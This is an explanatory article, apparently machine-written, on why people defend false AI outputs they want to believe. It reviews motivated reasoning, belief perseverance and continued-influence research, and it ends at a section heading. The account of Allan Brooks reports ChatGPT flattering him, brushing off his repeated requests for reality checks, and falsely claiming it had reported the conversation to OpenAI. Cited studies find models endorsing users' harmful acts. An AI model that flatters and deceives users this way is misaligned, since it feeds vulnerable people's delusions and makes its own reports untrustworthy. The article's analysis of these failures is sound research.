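# Why people defend implausible AI outputs they want to believe, and what corrects them

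## What it means to defend an AI output, and how a correction is measured

An AI output is any text, image, audio or video that an AI system generated, including a chatbot's advice. People sometimes defend an output, meaning that they stick to it or reason in its favour after meeting good reason to reject it. The output may be a chatbot's verdict that they were right in a quarrel, a grand theory built up over weeks of conversation, or a convincing video of an event that never happened. For decades, psychologists have studied the same behaviour toward ordinary falsehoods, such as retracted news and faked test results, and much of their vocabulary and method applies here too. Unlike a false newspaper story, a chatbot can generate a new answer to each doubt the user raises.

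### Allan Brooks and "chronoarithmics"

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, spent much of May 2025 believing that he had made a mathematical discovery in conversation with ChatGPT. Hill and Freedman reported his story in The New York Times that year. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, draws on their reporting and on a later analysis of the transcripts, and Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, gives a day-by-day sequence. Brooks is suing OpenAI, and the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists his suit among several coordinated in San Francisco. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf, reproduces dated messages, but its claims are one side's allegations, and OpenAI had not filed a defence when Milton wrote in March 2026.

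The conversation began on May 6, when Brooks asked about pi and wondered whether numbers might change over time. ChatGPT praised the idea, named it "chronoarithmics" and soon presented it as a way to break the encryption that banks and governments rely on. On May 15 Brooks wrote to warn the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others. Nolan reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness, and he did question what ChatGPT told him. Early on he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." His lawyers count more than 50 requests for a reality check. On May 13 he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop. ChatGPT denied it and cited the code he had been running as proof. Six days later he mentioned that his brother thought he was manic. ChatGPT listed reasons why he was not deluded, including his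 requests for peer review, verification and expert opinion.

Google's chatbot, Gemini, did help Brooks out of his belief, as short versions of the story say, but by Milton's account it had also encouraged him earlier in May. Brooks had asked it about the theory, with prompts that he later recognised as leading, and it answered that if chronoarithmics were viable he would be a modern-day Einstein. He took this back to ChatGPT, which agreed enthusiastically, and the "if" was forgotten. On May 24 he opened a new Gemini chat and asked, in neutral terms, how likely it was that such a framework would be wrong if someone had one. Gemini answered that the odds of a real discovery were "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks still believed the theory. He asked about the benchmarks that ChatGPT had reported, then about whether ChatGPT was running any calculations at all, and then spent half an hour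 passing each chatbot's replies to the other, until he could no longer believe it.

It is hard to tell what changed Brooks's mind, because the neutral question, the point-by-point rebuttals and the silence of the dozens of researchers he had written to all affected him at about the same time. ChatGPT's later apology is poor evidence about what had happened. In the same exchange, ChatGPT claimed that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI's staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcripts, learned from the company that ChatGPT had no such ability, Nolan reports. The cases that become public are also a selected group. The founder of the Human Line Project, a support organisation for which Brooks now works, has heard from more than 400 people with similar stories, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. People who dropped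 a flattering idea after ten minutes, or who still believe one, have no reason to write in.

### Four things that look alike

People who repeat a false AI output look much the same from the outside, but their repetition can reflect at least four different states of mind.

Sometimes the person has not noticed the error. Brooks had no training in computer science and, Milton writes, no idea what his code was doing, so when ChatGPT described a test as a success, he had little way to tell whether it was. This is not defending the output, because the person does not yet have a good reason to reject it that they can understand. They may well give up the belief as soon as a competent friend points out the mistake.

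Explaining a problem away is different because the person has noticed the contrary evidence and reconciled it with the belief. When Brooks's brother told him to snap out of it, Brooks came away trusting the chatbot more than his brother. The complaint alleges that when the security agencies did not answer, ChatGPT's replies attributed the silence to how serious the discoveries were. CBS News describes a similar pattern in Micky Small, a Los Angeles screenwriter to whom ChatGPT had promised a meeting with her soulmate. Nobody came to the beach on the appointed evening, but she kept believing. About a month later she went to a bookstore, again on ChatGPT's recommendation, and her belief collapsed when nobody came there either, though this was nearly the same evidence as the first time.

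A person can also fully accept a correction and still be influenced by the false claim. Suppose a manager reads an AI-written summary that wrongly states that a job applicant once stole from an employer. A colleague explains that the system confused two people with the same name. The manager believes this and would repeat it if asked, but she still rates the applicant as slightly less trustworthy than she would have if she had never read the summary. Nothing in Brooks's public statements shows whether anything like this happened to him. Interviews are a bad way to find out, because people cannot report an influence they are unaware of.

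Finally, some people endorse an output that they know to be false. Someone may share an AI-generated picture of a politician ignoring flood victims, knowing that it isn't a real photograph, because it expresses what they think of the politician. Brooks's conduct is strong evidence that he was not doing this. He wrote to government agencies under his own name, used up a week of vacation and checked the street for surveillance vans, which someone only playing with a claim would be unlikely to do.

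Users who suspect a chatbot of flattery still don't know that its claims are false, because a flatterer can be right. Brooks at one point teased ChatGPT about the "hype man" it had become. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that both he and another user, the accountant Eugene Torres, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and kept spiralling anyway.

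### The terms

Belief perseverance is continuing to hold a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. For example, a student might still think she has a gift for the subject after learning that her excellent test score was invented. The belief that persists is a conclusion, which the person usually holds openly.

The continued-influence effect is narrower. It occurs when information still shapes a person's judgements after they understand that it has been retracted, as with the manager and the job applicant. Some experiments test for it by showing viewers a deepfake confession (a fabricated video of someone admitting to a crime) after warning them that it is fake.

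Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants. It need not involve conscious dishonesty; someone may just ask "can I believe this?" of welcome claims and "must I believe this?" of unwelcome ones. Small described this pull to CBS News when she said ChatGPT's stories were everything she had dreamed of, "so I wanted to believe it", but her wanting to believe them does not show that the desire caused her belief.

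Unlike the other terms, sycophancy describes the AI system, specifically its tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they deserve it. Chandra and colleagues trace it to training on human ratings, since people often rate agreeable answers highly. Adler ran OpenAI's own classifiers on one of Brooks's conversations, and they flagged about 86% of more than 200 ChatGPT messages for unwavering agreement. The Tech Justice Law Project cites this figure against OpenAI.

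Overreliance is accepting an AI output when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it by giving people a task with AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. People can over-rely on an output without defending it if nobody has given them a reason to doubt it. How often people reject correct advice also matters, because a warning that made them distrust everything would reduce overreliance without making them better at telling good answers from bad ones.

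### Measuring a correction

A case history cannot show how much a correction achieved, because nobody knows what Brooks would have believed on May 25 without it, or what he would have thought of his own abilities had he never asked about pi. Experiments supply both comparisons by randomly assigning volunteers to three groups. The control group never sees the falsehood, the second group sees only the falsehood, and the third sees the falsehood and then the correction. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the assignment is random, differences between the group averages reflect what each group saw, apart from sampling error.

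The share of the falsehood's effect that the correction removed is then:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{uncorrected} - \text{corrected}}{\text{uncorrected} - \text{control}}$$

The bottom line is the whole effect of the falsehood, and the top line is the part that the correction undid.

Here is the job applicant example with invented numbers. Volunteers rate from 0 to 100 how likely the applicant is to be dishonest. The control group, which read an accurate summary, averages 20. Those who read the false summary average 60, and those who read it and then learned of the mix-up average 30. The false summary raised the average by 40 points and the correction lowered it by 30, so the correction removed 30/40, or 75%, of the effect. The remaining 10 points are the residual influence.

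Belief fell from 60 to 30 after the correction, but the accusation still had some influence, because the corrected group averaged 10 points above people who never encountered the accusation. A study without a control group could show that belief fell, but not whether the influence was gone. The same drop from 60 to 30 would mean the correction had removed all of the accusation's effect if the control average were 30, but only half if it were 0.

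Even with all three groups, the result can be misread. If the difference between the corrected group and the control group is not statistically significant, some of the effect may still remain. For example, if the 10-point gap had a margin of error of 12 points either way, it would not be significant, but the data would be compatible with a true gap of 22 points, more than half of the original effect. Percentages can also mislead when the starting effect is small. If the false summary had moved ratings only from 20 to 24, a correction that brought them down to 22 would appear to remove 50% of the effect, though the two-point change might be noise. The share removed can also be below zero, when the correction backfires, or above 100%, when people overcorrect and trust the applicant more than the control group does.

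The same average can come from two quite different populations. If corrected readers average 30, every one of them might have ended near 30, accepting the correction but keeping a bit of suspicion. Or three quarters might have gone all the way back to 20 while the rest explained the correction away and stayed at 60. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask both a direct question (did the applicant steal?) and an inferential one (would you let this person handle cash?), then check whether people who answer the direct question correctly still differ from the control group on the inferential one. However, the people who accept a correction may be those whom the falsehood never influenced much, so comparing only them with the whole control group tends to make the correction look more effective than it was.

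There are four main explanations of why people defend AI outputs. They may be protecting something they wish were true. They may still believe an explanation they built after the evidence for it no longer holds up. They may be reasoning soundly from a source that keeps agreeing with them, which Chandra and colleagues explore by simulating a perfectly rational user talking to a flattering chatbot. Or some may know the output is false and endorse it to express something else. Researchers have tried four remedies: labels identifying content as AI-made, explanations alongside the output, warnings or prompts that raise doubt, and detailed corrections that explain what is wrong and why.

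## The view that people defend what they wish were true

If ChatGPT had been right, Allan Brooks would have been a mathematical genius and Micky Small would have met her soulmate. The most familiar explanation for why they kept believing it is that they wanted to. Psychologists have developed a more careful version of this explanation.

### How a wish can change a conclusion

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people cannot simply believe what pleases them, contrary to the everyday idea of wishful thinking. By her account, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they can find enough support. The wish affects their search for support by influencing which memories come to mind, which general rules they apply and which new theories they put together.

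In Kunda's example, people who want to believe they will succeed academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and may work out a theory of why their personality suits them to study. Everything they recall may be true, but they don't notice that they also know things that would support the opposite conclusion, so they feel they have been objective. Kunda wrote that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

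This limit should be weaker for someone with a chatbot. A man who wanted to think he was right in a quarrel once had to find reasons himself or get them from a friend, but a chatbot will write fluent reasons for almost any conclusion on request. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review article, argues that users ask leading questions, stop when they get a coherent answer and then treat that answer as independent confirmation. The article contains no new data, but its description fits Brooks's first exchange with Gemini, which included leading prompts.

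In a well-known experiment published in 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed that wishes affect how people treat evidence. They told volunteers they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each volunteer put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description, which Decision Science News reprints in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, the volunteers hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result. They were also more likely to test themselves again, and they rated the test as less accurate.

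Ditto and Lopez found a similar pattern when people judged someone else. Volunteers turned over cards with damning information about a student, one at a time, until they felt able to judge his intelligence. Those who liked him kept turning cards over, apparently looking for something good, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people ask "can I believe this?" about claims they want to be true and "must I believe this?" about claims they don't. One piece of supporting evidence is enough for a yes to the first question, and one flaw in the evidence is enough for a no to the second. Nearly every claim has some support and nearly all evidence has some flaw, so a person can apply both standards in good faith and end up believing mostly what suits him. ChatGPT's report of a successful test would pass the lenient standard, while a brother's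 worry would fail the strict one because the brother might not have understood the theory.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, showed that the strict question can make people reason better. In the Wason task, people see four cards and a rule, and must work out which cards they need to turn over to check the rule. Usually only about 20% get it right, because most people look for cards that could confirm the rule and overlook one that could refute it. Dawson and colleagues first gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire that sorted them into high or low "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions were. The students then tested a claim about a group of monks and rabbis. Half of the claims were that everyone low in lability had died early, and the rest were that everyone high in lability had.

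The four cards read "low lability", "high lability", "early death" and "late death". To check the claim about low lability, a student has to turn over "low lability" and "late death", since either card could reveal someone with low lability who died late. Of the 20 students whose own type was not at issue, 2 (10%) chose correctly, compared with 11 (46%) of the 24 for whom the claim implied an early death of their own. Neither the wording of the claim nor the student's type made a significant difference on its own, so the improvement came from the match between them. The sample is small, but the gap is large. It suggests that people who accept a flattering output may be able to find its flaw, and would do so if they disliked it.

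### What flattering AI does to people's judgements

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI systems give people the conclusion they would like. They put 11,587 queries to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open-weight systems, and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some queries described harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature or lying about having sent documents, and the models endorsed 47% of these.

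Another 2,000 queries came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues used only posts whose writers had lost the vote, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The human rate on these posts is zero because of how the researchers selected them, so this gap exaggerates how much models and people differ in general.

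They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either flattering or critical. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend things. The table gives the average difference in ratings between the flattered and criticised groups.

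| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, reply warm or machine-like in tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about one's own conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering systems somewhat more, and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions.

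Kunda's theory could explain why this works so well. A person who wants to feel objective needs a source that seems impartial, and participants often described the flattering systems as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The more objective they thought the adviser was, the more its flattery raised their sense of being right and lowered their willingness to make amends. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which a user would have needed to reach the unwelcome conclusion.

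Every participant got either approval or disapproval, so the experiments do not show whether flattery pushed ratings up, criticism pulled them down, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies, but people often read those as approval. In the live chats, nobody knows who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels, and some of those who felt in the right may well have been. The imagined dilemmas avoid this problem, but the stakes in them were someone else's.

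Newer models also flatter users, as the now-old ones that Cheng and colleagues tested did. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini. With no special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one standard set of questions. They also used instructions to create three other versions of the model, an "objective" one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, a mildly flattering one and a strongly flattering one. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%.

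Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions with one of these versions, in chats of up to seven exchanges. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate more, whether a four-day working week should become standard and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary model. But they changed their minds at about the same rate whichever version they had talked to. Another 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

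People can therefore enjoy agreement without changing their conclusions, and the high ratings they give flattering systems are weak evidence that they believe them. The finding about opinions is uncertain, though. With roughly 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could have missed a moderate effect, and the ordinary model already flattered users so much that the flattering versions had little room to differ from it. One result does fit Kunda's idea that people yield to reasons when they have to. People were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective version than after talking to the ordinary one.

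Having a wish about one's own future is closer to Brooks's situation than having a view on plastics. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people fill in sham astrology and personality questionnaires and play a simulated investment game. Each participant then read invented predictions about their future as an investor, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received favourable predictions and the other half unfavourable ones. Those who received unfavourable predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about a third of a point.

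This gap was about the same size for all three sources, so flattery helped AI predictions no more than it helped horoscopes. Overall, AI predictions seemed more valid than astrological ones by 0.66 points. People who scored higher on tests of analytic thinking were not significantly less taken in, which fits Kunda's view that motivated reasoning is real reasoning from a biased selection of information. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis on the same 238 people, reports that favourable predictions also seemed more reliable, useful and personal. This is an early result from a single sample, and it needs repeating with predictions that people can check.

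These experiments show that people accept agreeable outputs more readily, which is a necessary first step towards defending them, but none tested whether people defend an output once it is challenged. Lee's investors were not told that the predictions were invented and then asked whether they still believed them, and Cheng's flattered participants were not given the case for the other side afterwards.

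### Wanting something and expecting it

A serious objection to this view is that what people want to be true is usually also what they already think is likely. Most people hope they are healthy and have good grounds to think so. If they doubt a bad test result, they may only be responding as anyone should to a surprising one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 in every 100 people have the enzyme deficiency and that the test is right 80% of the time, whether or not the person has it. Of 100 people who take the test, 4 of the 5 with the deficiency get a bad result, but so do 19 of the 95 without it. So a bad result is correct for only 4 people in 23, or about 17%, while a good result is correct for 76 people in 77, or about 99%. Even a woman with no feelings about her health should accept the good result at once and recheck the bad one, as Ditto and Lopez's volunteers did.

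Kunda knew the 1970s version of this objection, in which critics pointed out that a purely cognitive explanation could account for every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning. Some theorists concluded that no experiment could settle the matter. In 2020 Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised the same objection to research on politics. A typical experiment shows people on the left and the right the same evidence and treats any difference in their judgments as motivated. But the two sides differ in their existing beliefs about the topic as well as in what they would like to be true, and either could produce the difference.

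It is well established that people judge otherwise similar information differently depending on their politics. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined many experiments on this and found an average correlation of 0.245 between people's politics and their judgement, with little difference between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). In a reply to critics, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto et al. (2019) noted among other things that laypeople also regard these studies as demonstrations of bias. That is a reasonable point about what "bias" means, but it doesn't show whether people's wishes or their earlier beliefs caused the difference.

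The objection applies to the AI studies. Lee's participants may have expected to do well as investors, and Lee and colleagues don't list that expectation among the things they controlled for. People who recall a quarrel of their own presumably think, as well as hope, that they were mostly in the right. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts so that opinions could change, as they explain in the 2025 version of their paper. That makes firm prior beliefs less likely but doesn't rule them out.

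In an experiment on medical self-diagnosis, expectation affected how people responded to AI advice even when they had no wish for a particular answer. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, gave 81 people short descriptions of patients and asked them to choose among three diagnoses and rate their confidence. A synthetic voice then recommended either the diagnosis they had chosen or a different one, and they decided again. Over 648 trials, people changed their answer 45.7% of the time after the AI contradicted them and 1.2% after it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence, while contradiction barely changed it but made them take longer to decide. A warm, human-sounding voice and a flat, robotic one had the same effect.

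Röthlingshöfer and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias. The gap between 45.7% and 1.2% is poor evidence for that, since even an unbiased person has no reason to change an answer that has just received support. If anything, people gave way rather easily to a recorded voice. The extra time is more relevant to this dispute. The patients were strangers, and no diagnosis was better news than another for the person choosing, yet people still spent longer on the result that contradicted them, much as Ditto and Lopez's volunteers did with the strip. So spending longer on an unwelcome result does not by itself show that a person is defending a wish.

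To show that wishes matter, an experiment has to vary what people wish were true while holding constant what they expect to be true. Dawson and colleagues' card task comes fairly close. The students had just learned their lability type and probably had no opinion on whether it shortened people's lives. But young people generally expect to live a long time, so a claim that implied otherwise may have struck them as improbable as well as unpleasant. Dawson and colleagues mention earlier research in which people did modestly better on the task when they suspected that the rule was false. That effect might explain part of the rise from 10% to 46%, but would not easily explain all of it.

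A 2017 study of the 2016 US presidential election separated the effects of wishes and expectations more cleanly. Tappin, Leslie van der Leer and Ryan McKay asked 900 people whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win, then showed them evidence about the likely result. Many people wanted one candidate to win but expected the other to, so the two influences could have opposite effects. Participants revised their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it matched what they had expected. Researchers can't assign political loyalties at random, so some other difference between the two camps could have contributed. Even so, the study is good evidence that wishes have an effect of their own, and it comes partly from a researcher who later pressed the objection.

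None of the AI experiments described here separates the effect of people's wishes from the effect of their prior beliefs. Researchers could easily do this by repeating Lee's investment study, asking people beforehand how well they expected to do, and offering a randomly chosen half of them a bonus that they would receive only if their investments did badly. If those people found a gloomy AI prediction more believable than others with the same expectations did, the bonus would be the reason. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that wishes make people accept AI outputs rests on older research about other kinds of evidence and on AI results that prior belief could also explain.

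### What should follow for the remedies

If people defend AI outputs mainly because they want them to be true, a label saying that AI made something should mostly reduce belief in content people already dislike. When people dislike a claim, they ask "must I believe this?", and the label gives them a reason not to. When they like it, they ask "can I believe this?" and disregard the label, since AI content is often accurate, so the label should do little to reduce their belief in a flattering verdict or a video they hope is real.

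Cheng and colleagues' second experiment is mild evidence against this idea. They told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. If people had used the AI label to dismiss criticism, the label would have narrowed the gap between flattered and criticised participants. The gap did not change significantly. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies as lower in quality, but its flattery and criticism influenced them as much as a person's did. However, they were imagining themselves in other people's dilemmas, so they may not have wished very hard to be in the right.

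AI explanations could make matters worse. If people hold back from a welcome conclusion only because they lack a respectable argument for it, they would accept it once an AI system supplied one. They would also quickly approve the reasoning behind an answer they like, even when it contains a flaw, and be much better at spotting the same flaw behind an answer they dislike. An explanation would help most if it set out the evidence against the answer, because hopeful readers are unlikely to look for it.

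The timing of a warning to be careful should also matter. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people were told they would have to justify their judgements to others. They reasoned more carefully and showed less of several common biases, but only if they were told before they saw the information. Telling them after they had seen it, but before they gave a judgement, made no difference. So a warning banner on a flattering chatbot should do more good at the start of a conversation than after the compliments.

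Encouraging people to be accurate is not enough if they lack a better method. In several of the studies Kunda reviewed, incentives or instructions to be accurate left the bias in place, and in one they made it worse, because people thought harder with a poor method. Offers of money don't help much with the card task either. In Dawson and colleagues' study, students who found the rule threatening succeeded because they looked for a counterexample. A prompt such as "what would you expect to see if this were false?" should therefore work better than "AI can make mistakes", since it gives hopeful users the question they would ask unprompted if they didn't want to believe the output.

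If people can believe what they want only while they have reasons, detailed corrections should work best, because taking away the reasons should weaken the belief. Kunda noted that strong arguments often force people to accept conclusions they dislike. Brooks kept his belief after Gemini gave him only an estimate of the odds, and lost it after he had questioned the support for the theory. One would expect this if he needed reasons, though other things were happening to him at the same time.

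On this view, a correction is unwelcome news, so people will tend to examine it strictly and treat any gap in it as a reason to doubt it. It should work less well the more they hoped the claim was true. Its effect should also fade faster in people who go back to a chatbot that produces new reasons to believe the claim on demand.

The best test of this view uses people who have nothing at stake. Someone who watches a deepfake of a stranger confessing, and knows from a clear warning that it is fake, gains nothing from believing the stranger is guilty. If wishes were the whole explanation, that viewer should judge the stranger as someone who never saw the video would. Any remaining influence from the video would have to come from something else.

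## The view that an explanation, once built, outlasts its evidence

People also hold on to beliefs they have no reason to want. Psychologists at Stanford University showed this in the 1970s by giving volunteers false test results and then fully retracting the results. Their explanation, which does not involve wishes, is that a person who learns something surprising works out why it might be true, and those reasons keep making it seem likely after the original evidence is gone.

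### Beliefs that survive a full retraction

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked volunteers to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, a task that supposedly measured sensitivity to other people. The experimenters told some volunteers that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their answers. They then told half the volunteers that the scores had been assigned at random in advance. These volunteers understood and believed this, but those given good scores still rated their ability higher than those given bad scores did, and expected to do better in future.

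In a second experiment, other volunteers watched the scoring and overheard the retraction. The retracted scores also continued to affect their opinions of the person they had watched, though they had nothing to gain from a stranger being good or bad at judging suicide notes. A longer debriefing, in which the experimenters also described how false impressions persist, generally removed the volunteers' mistaken beliefs about themselves. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) reviewed early work on debriefing and found that standard debriefing generally failed to fully correct the effects of several types of deception.

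Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether explaining a belief helps it outlast its evidence. Of their 70 Stanford students, 10 formed a control group. The other 60 read about two trainee firefighters, one who had succeeded in the job and one who had failed, and saw each man's answers to five dilemmas that offered a risky and a cautious choice. Half of them read that the successful man preferred risks, and half that he preferred caution. These 60 students wrote a page explaining the link between attitude to risk and success. Two thirds of them then learned that the experimenters had invented the evidence, had given other students the opposite evidence, and did not know the true answer themselves. Finally, all 70 students estimated how often good and bad firefighters in general would choose the risky option.

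Students who had never seen the two cases thought that good firefighters would choose the risky option 25.5 percentage points more often than bad ones. Those who had read that risk-takers succeed put the difference at 51.8 points without the retraction and 36.0 after it. Those who had read the opposite put it at −14.2 and −1.3. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the beliefs had survived "virtually intact", because the drop was not statistically significant. But measured against the students who had seen neither case, the retraction undid about 60% of the effect in the first group and about a third in the second. Both figures are rough, because each group had only 10 to 20 people.

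In their second experiment, they had only some of the 60 students write an explanation. Each remaining gap in the table is the average answer of the half of the students who had read that risk-takers succeed minus the average of the half who had read the reverse. A perfect retraction would bring every gap to about zero.

| Question | No retraction | Retraction, after writing an explanation | Retraction, no explanation written |
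|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices by good versus bad firefighters | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| The same, for five new dilemmas | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predictions about four new trainees (scale of −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Between 67% and 84% of the gap remained among students who had written an explanation, compared with 15% to 48% among those who had not. So beliefs can persist without a written explanation, but writing one strengthens them. On the first question alone, the effect of writing was not significant, and it came entirely from the students who had read that cautious men succeed. They may have needed an explanation more, since most people already tended to believe the opposite.

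The kind of explanation students wrote seems to have mattered too. Some gave general reasons, such as that a good firefighter must brave danger to save people, while others only restated the two cases. In the first experiment, beliefs persisted much more strongly among students who gave general reasons. The second experiment showed the same pattern, but the difference was not significant. At the end, all the students could describe the retraction accurately and none doubted it, but they thought it irrelevant to the true relationship between risk-taking and success. One student, who had read that risk-takers succeed, warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative."

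Any one of these students may have been reasonable, as Anderson and colleagues accept. Thinking about burning buildings may have reminded the student of something true about firefighting, and it would still be true even though the two case studies were fake. But the students got their opinions by chance, and the two halves ended up with opposite ones, so many of them must have been too confident. They had considered reasons for only one side, and the retraction did not prompt them to think of reasons for the other.

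### The warehouse fire

The students in the firefighter study still held an opinion they would have defended openly. The continued-influence effect is subtler, because people accept the correction and use the falsehood anyway. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, studied it with a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. Readers learn from an early report that there were cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet near a short circuit, and from a later one that the closet was empty. They then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

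*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), a shorter account of this work, reports an experiment with 61 students. Students who saw a correction made an average of 3.40 inferences involving the paint and gas, not significantly fewer than the 3.88 made by those who never saw one, even though 80% of the corrected students remembered the correction. When asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas. A researcher who had asked only that question would have concluded that few students still believed the false report.

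A third group read that the warehouse closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. They remembered this just as well but averaged only 1.13 such inferences. The information therefore influenced people only when it helped explain the fire.

Johnson and Seifert then tried giving people a different cause, in a study of 81 students. Those who saw no correction made an average of 4.32 inferences involving the paint and gas. Those who read a correction saying the closet had been empty made 4.14, and those who also read that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances made 2.60. A control group that read about the rags but never about paint or gas made 2.10. Relative to the control group, the plain correction removed about 8% of the effect, and the correction with another cause removed about 77%.

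The benefit of giving people another cause is the best-known practical finding in the literature, but that benefit was incomplete. When Johnson and Seifert counted only direct mentions of the paint and gas, the group given another cause averaged 3.25, barely below the 3.47 among students who saw no correction. The control group averaged 0.29. The new cause changed people's conclusions about the fire more than it reduced their mentions of the old one.

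The original effect was probably also larger than usual. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated one of the 1994 experiments online with 44 French speakers, who divided points among possible answers. Those who read the claim about the closet and then saw it corrected gave 21.7 of 60 points to answers based on it, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original 1.52. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

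Laurent and colleagues also describe two 2019 experiments by Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers that found no difference between the groups. The control group in these experiments had read that a closet "reportedly" holding paint and gas was empty. Either the correction worked completely, or merely denying that the paint was there made people think of it as much as the false report did.

### Two accounts of what goes wrong

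On one account, a retraction leaves a gap in the reader's mental model, the chain of causes and effects that makes sense of an event. In the warehouse example, a short circuit ignites paint and gas, which explode and produce toxic smoke. The correction removes the paint and gas, leaving the explosions and smoke without a cause. When they have to explain these events, many readers go back to the paint and gas, which still fit, rather than leave the question open.

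According to the other account, the reader stores both the claim and its retraction in memory. A question about toxic smoke immediately brings paint to mind because the two are associated, but remembering that the report of paint was wrong takes effort. If the reader doesn't make that effort, or remembers the claim but not where it came from, the claim influences the answer. The reader still knows the claim is false and would say so if asked directly.

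The two accounts lead to different predictions. If the problem is a gap, a correction should work much better when it supplies another cause, and falsehoods that explain nothing should lose their influence easily. If the problem is memory, a falsehood should be harder to correct when people have heard it often, are distracted, or have had time to forget the details, and linking the correction closely to the original claim should help.

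The warehouse results favour the gap account. The group that received only a denial remembered it better than the group that also learned about the rags (95% against 75%), yet the denial had less effect on their conclusions. This does not rule out the memory account, because each group had only about 20 people, and someone who recalls a correction when asked about it may not think of it while explaining the smoke. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an experiment that tracked readers' eye movements, supports the memory account. It found that the original claim continued to influence people significantly less when the correction reminded them of it than when it did not.

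*Did he or didn't he?* notes that retracted claims about events keep their influence fairly reliably, while results for retracted claims about a person's character are mixed. The gap account can also explain this difference, possibly because a list of someone's unrelated actions has no causal chain to break. If so, the manager who read that a job applicant had once stolen from an employer might disregard the accusation more easily once it was retracted than if it had also explained why the applicant left that job. Most researchers do not treat the accounts as mutually exclusive, and *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* presents them as complementary.

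### How much survives, and whether corrections backfire

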